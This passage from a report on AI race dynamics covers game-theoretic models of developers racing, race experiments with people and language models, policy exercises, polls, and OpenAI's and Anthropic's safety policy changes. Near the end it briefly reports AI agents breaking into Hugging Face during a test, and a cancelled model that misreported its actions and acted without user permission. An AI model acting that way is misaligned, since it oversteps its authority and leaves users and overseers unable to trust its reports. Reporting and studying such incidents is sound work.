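If one developer cuts its research to 0.06 percent and the other two face no limit, those two slow down only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A slight slowdown could backfire, because the rivals speed up in response if the prize is worth less than three times each developer's own stake. A joint pledge would not hold either, since at the slow pace each developer would gain a great deal by breaking it.

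Publication works much better in the model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule even without that rule. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest. The hazard externality would also disappear, because each developer's research would bring forward its rivals' arrival and their risk, so the developer would get a third of the benefit and bear a third of the harm.

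Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this. Findings come out late, companies keep some private, and foreign rivals can read the published ones too. Open-weight releases are even further from the ideal, since rivals receive a finished model but not the research that will produce the next one.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer can still choose any research share and gains as much as before from a high one. The model gives this result because the accord sets no limit on speed, so this result is not evidence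 about how well the audits will work.

The audits might lead companies to do more safety research. If every developer put 25 percent of its compute into safety but kept racing, each would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the developers also followed a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1 percent. A law requiring the audits would still let each company choose its own speed.

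AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would limit speed. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every developer's capability research to 5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, even if safety research stays at 5 percent.

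### Where the calibration fails

The contest's large role follows partly from an assumption. Gan had no data on how much a head start is worth, and so assumed that racing developers pick a research share of 50 percent and chose the κ that produces it. At that share, the value of a month is 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest has to account for the rest. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period. If developers hurry because customers will pay more for a better model next month, the calculation attributes that haste to the contest.

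For some inputs, such as a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ works. The same 75 percent risk then falls within fewer months, so each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous, and a developer avoids more risk by hurrying. If the period lasts nine months and its rivals put 50 percent of their compute into research, a developer does better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. This matters because, as Gan notes, the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months. With κ at its baseline value, developers facing a nine-month period put 95 percent of their compute into research.

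The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Delay is then worth so little that discounting and the hazard externality would push developers past 50 percent even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. Someone who accepts them has reason to expect racing, but because of discounting and the hazard externality rather than the cause Gan emphasizes.

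Gan considers only a constant research share, which makes the common rule look less efficient than it could be. AI Futures Project points out that most of the extra time from a constant share comes early, when models are weaker. Extra time is more useful late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and the models can help more with safety research. The long delay also depends on compute doubling every six months for almost six years, and investors might not pay for that if better models arrived so slowly.

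### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment and see what the other has done. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and AI oversight institutions, rises steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold.

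Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at top speed. Under the pacing strategy, if both firms are at the threshold, they advance as fast as it rises. If both are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm is behind the other, it hurries to catch up, while the leader works out whether to wait.

A firm's profits grow at the rate α from its own progress at top speed and shrink at the smaller rate β from its rival's. Suppose the two are level on the threshold. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β), and with a discount rate of r each firm is worth this many times its current profits:

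P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them at the rate λ:

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

If the real hazard changes over the course of the race, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. Both firms prefer pacing when P is greater than R, which simplifies to

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

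The left side is the danger they avoid by pacing and the right side is the growth they give up.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, the discount rate r is 3 and the hazard rate λ is 0.9. The value of pacing, P, is then 1/2.5, or 0.40, and the value of racing, R, is 1/2.9, or 0.345. The unit of time is arbitrary. If r is set to 10 percent a year, λ is 3 percent a year, pacing is worth 12 years of current profits and racing is worth 10.3.

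Both firms may race even though they would rather pace. If a firm at the threshold has a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens, slowing down means giving up growth of (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profits. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 in the example. With λ at 0.9, the leader gets 0.340 times its current profits by pacing until the rival draws level and 0.345 times by racing from the start. A firm that is behind cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the leader.

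With these numbers, what the firms prefer and what they may end up doing differ only in the middle range:

| Effective hazard | What two level firms prefer | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Pacing | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing | Pacing |

In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium. In the lowest range, the firms agree with each other but may disagree with the public, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to a firm only through its own lost profits. Both firms may therefore prefer to race even if a disaster would kill millions of people.

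Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the two limits in the table would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A government could therefore encourage pacing by paying for safety research. But firms already far above the threshold would have to wait a long time in danger for safety to catch up. Beyond some distance, which nobody knows how to measure for real AI systems, they do better to keep racing.

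### Hidden progress and distrust

Developers often use a model internally for some time before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and affects profits and risk. During the delay, a firm can race while its rival still believes that both are pacing. By the time the rival responds, the racing firm has a lead it can keep permanently.

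In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and the limit in Fudenberg and Koh's formula varies widely with the danger. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a constant hazard of 3 percent a year above the threshold, pacing could survive a delay of 18 years. With a hazard of 1.8 percent, just above the level at which the firms prefer pacing at all, the limit is about one year. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could report progress before release.

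Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, teams took more risk when they knew one another's capabilities. The teams could use that knowledge only to judge how much safety to give up, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to check whether a rival has slowed down and to punish it if it has not.

*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop. It shows that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. At that level, a firm left alone in the race would rather stop than continue. Its rival knows this, so the rival can stop first and expect the firm to follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may instead race until disaster is certain.

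Trust matters as well as visibility. In a version of the model where each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, low trust leads to disaster in every equilibrium, and moderate trust allows either an immediate stop or a race to disaster. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because each firm would like to stop second and loses less by waiting if it learns quickly that its rival has stopped. The early stop becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

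### Deploying at an expected loss

The bleakest of these models is in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which a shared catastrophe deters nobody. The race has reached its last stage, and each of two players decides whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

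first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player goes first or second, so a player prefers to go first whenever V is more than I/π. But it expects a gain only if V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Between these two thresholds, which the paper calls the "suicide region," players race even though they expect to lose by it. If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 200, the region runs from 20 to 220. At a V of 100, going first is worth −60 and going second is worth −100. If D doubles, the region extends from 20 to 420.

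A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. If it puts its own chance of success at 60 percent and its rival's at 50, that fear adds 20 to the value of going first when D is 200, and 40 when D is 400.

The paper proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make developers post a deposit before deployment, which they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification. To make one player as cautious as the two would be if they acted together, the deposit would have to be twice D, which no company could afford if D is the cost of global ruin. The second is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away a rising share of extremely large profits. In the numerical example, the loser would have to receive about 48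 percent of the value of AGI before the players stopped racing at a loss.

All of this assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If neither player deployed, each would get 0 in the example. The paper accepts that reliable monitoring could let a player wait while its rival was still far from AGI. Near the end of the race, however, a player that learned through monitoring that it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

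### When developers need a binding rule

Self-interest is enough to make firms slow down without a rule only in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and only if the danger to their own profits is large. In Gan's model, each developer sets one research share for the whole period, so nobody can punish a rival for breaking a pledge. In the preemption model, one player's deployment ends the game, so there is no later round in which to retaliate. Pacing without a rule is therefore most plausible while companies can see one another's progress and have time to respond, and least plausible close to a decisive strategic advantage.

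The models also differ on how a frightening accident would affect the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms might move from racing to pacing if they learned that the hazard was higher than they had thought. In the preemption model, the same news either changes nothing or speeds up the player who trusts its own system most, unless the accident leads governments to impose deposits or prize sharing.

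The kind of rule developers need depends on which model is closer to the truth. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, each firm wants to pace as long as the other does, so a rule mainly has to get them started and keep their progress visible. In Gan's model, developers would need constant policing. At the pace of the common rule, another month of delay is worth 0.25 percent to the industry, but a single developer would accept it only for 8.3 percent, so each would have a strong reason to cheat. AI Futures Project accordingly wants auditors with extensive access inside the companies to check how they use their compute.

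None of the three models measures what would be best for the public. Gan's common rule maximizes the developers' joint payoff, Fudenberg and Koh's firms seek profits, and the preemption model's social planner adds up the two players' payoffs. Counting the harm to everyone else would justify a slower pace than even perfectly cooperating developers would choose, although counting what patients and consumers lose while they wait for better AI would justify a faster one.

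## Experiments, simulations and surveys on racing

The theoretical models describe what firms would do if they calculated their own interests correctly. Researchers have also put people, and more recently AI models, into simplified races to see what they choose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play such a race online for small sums of money.

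### A race for two pounds

Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with one other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average game lasted nine rounds. The player whose company was furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round. They got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

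Only the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 90 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of ending with nothing.

Of 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, 340 finished. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe after the first round, and what each player could expect to earn in an average game if both always made the same choice.

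| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points if both always choose Safe | Points if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 6.8 |

In the 10 percent group, choosing Unsafe was not a mistake, since two players who chose it would earn slightly more than two who chose Safe. In the 90 percent group, two players who chose Unsafe would lose almost everything, yet people chose it nearly as often. Even in that group, players had an incentive to choose Unsafe if their rival always chose Safe. A single Unsafe choice in nine rounds would then win the prize outright and raise a player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99.

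Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but this did not happen. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played either. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is weak evidence that the level of risk matters, because 67 of its 97 participants were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group, and the difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality and for the link between paired players.

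Fernández Domingos and Han found in unplanned analyses that players tended to copy each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. A second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, reduced that figure to 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless players happening to be paired together.

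The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. The rules also allowed only winners to suffer a setback, so a trailing player who chose Unsafe collected more points each round and risked nothing unless they caught up. A real developer that was behind could still cause a disaster and be sued for it.

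Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made them take more risk than they would have taken alone. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier tournament experiments that address that question more directly. People in those tournaments often took more risk when it improved their standing relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all, though the effect depended on the details of the contest.

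The players' tendency to rush when their opponent rushed seems the result most likely to apply to real developers, who also deal with each other repeatedly and watch each other's releases. But the players could see their opponent's every choice and exact level of risk, which no developer can. They were individuals deciding within two minutes, without safety staff, a board or a regulator, and they would never meet their opponent again after the game. A setback also hurt only the player who had it, so the game leaves out the risk that one developer's haste poses to others.

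### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe less often than people, at 22 and 33 percent.

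The next table gives Unsafe rates by maximum risk for five of the models, each with 20 players per group. The last row comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population by imitation.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after the first round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
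| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Theoretical model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these five models show the sudden shift to caution that the theory predicts at 90 percent risk. Claude Opus 5 did shift suddenly, but at a lower risk. It chose Unsafe in essentially every round at 10 percent and in essentially none at 90 percent, and its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it was also cautious at 60 percent. At each risk level, it made the choice that earns more if both players make it. A player can count on a copy of itself to make the same choice, but not on a stranger, so this policy might do worse against a stranger.

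Pham and colleagues use "extreme policies" to mean that each model kept to a narrow band of behavior, while individual people covered almost the whole range from always Safe to always Unsafe. They sorted the human games into four patterns. About 39 percent of people fell into the most cautious one, compared with 99.2 percent of GPT-5-nano's games and at most 1.7 percent of each Gemini model's games. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets hundreds of people against repeated runs of one system, and one person playing 60 games might behave just as narrowly.

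The models' choices varied much more with the risk attitude described in their prompt than people's choices did with their own. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and by 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model outside the main seven. Among people, the average share of Unsafe choices stayed between 49 and 62 percent across all attitudes to risk.

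In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. In several models of competition, risk rises with the number of rivals. These races are a poor test of that prediction because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk and group size.

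It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different and much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Its Unsafe rate ranged from zero to about 33 percent depending on the story used to present the same game. Larger models may do better, but most of the seven are also small, cheap models, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "frontier".

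These systems took part only as players and were not asked for advice, but executives and officials may well consult AI about whether to release a product now or test it for another month. The results give some reason to be careful about how they do it. Two companies that consult different models could get opposite answers to the same question. If several companies consult the same model, they lose the variety of judgment that a group of people would bring, and could all make the same error at once. Whoever writes the instructions may also decide the answer without meaning to, since a single line about the company's appetite for risk turned some models from almost always careful to almost always reckless.

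### Experts in the roles of governments and companies

Role-play exercises give up control over the rules of the contest, but their players are better informed and have far more moves to choose from. Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, typically has four teams, which represent governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A session lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Axios came away with the impression that the technology could develop in wildly different ways.

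TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told them this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

That exchange shows why such games can't be used to estimate probabilities. The players chose to escalate, and it's useful to know that experienced people will do so quickly. But the people running the game supplied the link between an export ban and an invasion. If the rules had made a ban simply weaken China, the same move would have looked shrewd. The share of sessions ending in war would therefore mostly reflect the designers' beliefs.

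RAND, a research organization that advises the American government, runs a more formal series of exercises. Participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. They diagnose a situation, discuss options drawn up by their staffs and recommend a response. Two reports on the series share the title *Infinite Potential*. One, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four runs of a scenario about a robot insurgency. The other, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), covers ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of a virus designed by AI.

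Ten runs with so many participants can reveal patterns in how players respond that a single session would miss. They can't show how often competition leads to such a release, because every run starts after one has happened. The players also represent only the American government, so the exercises are better evidence about how it might handle an emergency than about how OpenAI and Anthropic would treat each other before one.

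RAND's European exercises are more directly relevant to racing. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis, and that governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They suggest using public funding and government purchasing as leverage to get more information from developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep to a slower pace only if they see each other's progress in time to react. The exercises suggest that governments would have trouble both seeing that progress and reacting in time, at least if they waited for an emergency before setting up channels for sharing information and negotiating.

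Former officials know things that participants recruited through Prolific don't, such as how cabinet meetings go wrong. But in these games they have no shareholders and can't lose an election, and the game ends the same day. Someone who expected to negotiate with the other side for another ten years might play quite differently.

### What the public would give up to stay ahead

Voters elect the people who could set the pace of AI development. In most American polls in 2026, voters favored AI safety rules, and in several they did so even when the question mentioned China.

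Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of American voters, when made to choose in an April 2026 survey, preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. A month earlier, Jones's (2026) *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* reported similar results from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations. Its members have an interest in the result because AI threatens many of their jobs.

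RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* has the opposite emphasis. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0, "unimportant," to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest." Men and older people gave higher ratings, and RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. The two findings are compatible, because someone can think leadership is critical and still refuse to weaken safety rules for it. For predicting whether voters would tolerate a slowdown, a question about that tradeoff is more useful than a rating of importance.

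The most detailed of these polls is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents chose between pairs of policies:

| Choice offered | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
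| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |

The ban in these questions would last until research proved the more powerful systems safe. In a separate item, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This item comes closest to measuring opinion on speed, but it mentions no downside, and people tend to agree with survey statements. The wording of the first choice also favored one side, because the standards had to keep AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative left users responsible for illegal acts.

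In the same survey, support for banning local data centers depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When it was data centers with guardrails, support for an identically worded ban fell to 38 percent. The same survey could therefore be reported as showing that most voters want a ban or that most do not.

Smaller changes in wording can matter too. In 2023, the polling company YouGov found 58 to 61 percent of Americans in favor of pausing some AI development, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question but attributed the proposal to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and found 51 percent in favor. The Jamestown Foundation, an American institute that studies China, recounts both polls. Their samples also differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of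 the wording's effect.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in seven countries, including China. Respondents judged invented policies whose features varied at random, which let researchers measure how much each feature added to a policy's appeal. On average, people favored safety over innovation, government authority over private authority, and international rules over national ones, whatever AI was being used for. The preference for international rules fits poorly with the national-competitiveness framing, since people who mainly wanted their own country to win would have little reason to prefer rules made jointly with its rivals.

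That experiment varied the policies but did not test whether describing AI as a race changes people's opinions. To test that, a pollster would have to describe AI as a contest with China to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and leave China out for the rest. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 study by the AI governance research group GovAI, tried a version of this with different messages about an American-Chinese arms race. It concluded that anyone who wants to convey the dangers of such a race must also explain the trade-offs between policies. The study predates ChatGPT, DeepSeek and most of the export controls, and Americans now hear the race argument far more often than its respondents did, so the same messages could well have a different effect today.

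## What developers did about safety under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic face choices similar to those in the race experiments, but with billions of dollars at stake instead of a couple of pounds. Both have published some of the rules they mean to follow. OpenAI rewrote its rules in April 2025, and Anthropic in February 2026, to take account of less careful rivals. Still, developers have delayed, restricted or cancelled models, sometimes at real cost.

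### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week for safety checks on o3, a model it was about to release. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

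OpenAI gave a fuller version of that reply in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, which it revised within days of the report. OpenAI wrote that reasoning models gain new abilities with less training than earlier models needed, so it could release better models more often, and its testing had to keep up. If so, even a monopolist might spend less time testing each model. A small update also leaves testers less to discover than GPT-4 did. But a monopolist could have saved up its improvements and tested them together, which competition made harder for OpenAI. The reports are good evidence that testing got shorter, but weaker evidence of why.

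Under the revised framework, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain "more protective than the other AI developer."

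OpenAI's stated reason is that a careless release by another developer would limit how much risk its own safeguards could remove. This is convincing for some harms. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, blocking the same question in ChatGPT protects few people. The reason is less convincing when each system is a separate danger, because a company that loses control of its AI adds to the danger even if another company has already lost control of its own.

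Two companies with this clause could not take turns undercutting each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But one careless developer could still lead all the others to lower their protections to just above its own level. Even in ordinary decisions under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the clause's conditions do not apply to that judgment.

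Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so dropping it changed less than the wording suggests.

Commercial interest could explain the clause as well as concern about wasted effort. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about a later model, OpenAI acknowledged that extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work. Customers who run into these checks too often may switch to a company with fewer of them.

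### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fall behind. Anthropic removed this promise on February 24, 2026.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen," so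 it loosened its policy in anticipation of a race to the bottom.

One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor. Firstpost reported that the executive's company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could produce in one year as much AI progress as two years brought at the 2018–2024 rate.

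| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

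None of these requires a delay when several developers are close together and one of them is careless. The second is a promise to be careful if everyone else is, which is how a player in a stag hunt should behave. But it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful, so it lapses if even one of them neglects safety or keeps its safety work secret.

Anthropic may also have doubted that it could keep the old promise. It now recommends that anyone whose AI can automate research protect it even against attackers backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and closer monitoring but doesn't guarantee that level of protection. A company with no rivals would find the security problem just as hard but could take longer to solve it, so competition is still part of this explanation.

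An upcoming stock market listing is another possible motive, since investors would have wanted to know what might trigger a pause and how long it could last. Anthropic said it made part of the change because fixing lists of required controls in advance had proved too rigid.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic says in the policy that it always intended the document to change, and it lists three further versions by the end of May. Both points can be true. A company can revise a voluntary promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, which is when the public would most want it kept.

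### Models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has held back at least four releases since the middle of 2025.

| Model | What OpenAI did | Main reason given | What users got next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its open-weight model | Delayed it indefinitely in July 2025 | More safety tests | The gpt-oss models in August 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 | Postponed it by some weeks in mid-2026 | US government concerns about cyberattacks | GPT-5.6 in July 2026 |
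| GPT-6 Astra | Slowed it from August 7, 2026 | Possibly "critical" hacking ability | GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled it on September 28, 2026 | Deception and acting without permission | GPT-6.2 by November 23 |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, justified the first delay by pointing out that a company cannot take back published weights, according to *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). That is a good reason to test an open-weight model for longer than a closed one. However, Moonshot had released its open-weight Kimi K2 model hours earlier, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*, and OpenAI may have delayed to avoid an unflattering comparison. The postponement of GPT-5.6 was hardly voluntary, since it followed warnings from the US government (Holmberg,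 *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra is a better test of OpenAI's own rules. The company announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

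OpenAI responded by pausing only some of its work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed at the critical level and that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

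OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The rules written in 2025 evidently had some effect, but OpenAI judged for itself whether the danger existed and whether it had been dealt with. OpenAI also had a more immediate reason for caution, because during a test in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

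OpenAI went further when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and it would act without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

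In a simple race to the bottom, a company with a stronger model nearly ready would release it. OpenAI did not, though it probably lost less business by waiting than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a good model, and GPT-6.2 followed within two months (MacRumors, 2026). The faults also mattered commercially, because an agent that lies about its work is a poor product. In Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies, firms have good reason to fix the failures their customers can see.

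OpenAI also needed good publicity. It had just disclosed some incidents from June involving its models, according to a BBC story excerpted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the cancellation but complained that, without mandatory standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing."

### Restrictions at Anthropic and Moonshot

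MacRumors reported that Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected companies because a system that finds security flaws can also exploit them. Restricting access reduces the number of potential attackers, but Anthropic gives up sales. It also protects some of the company's lead by making distillation, or training another model on Mythos's outputs, harder.

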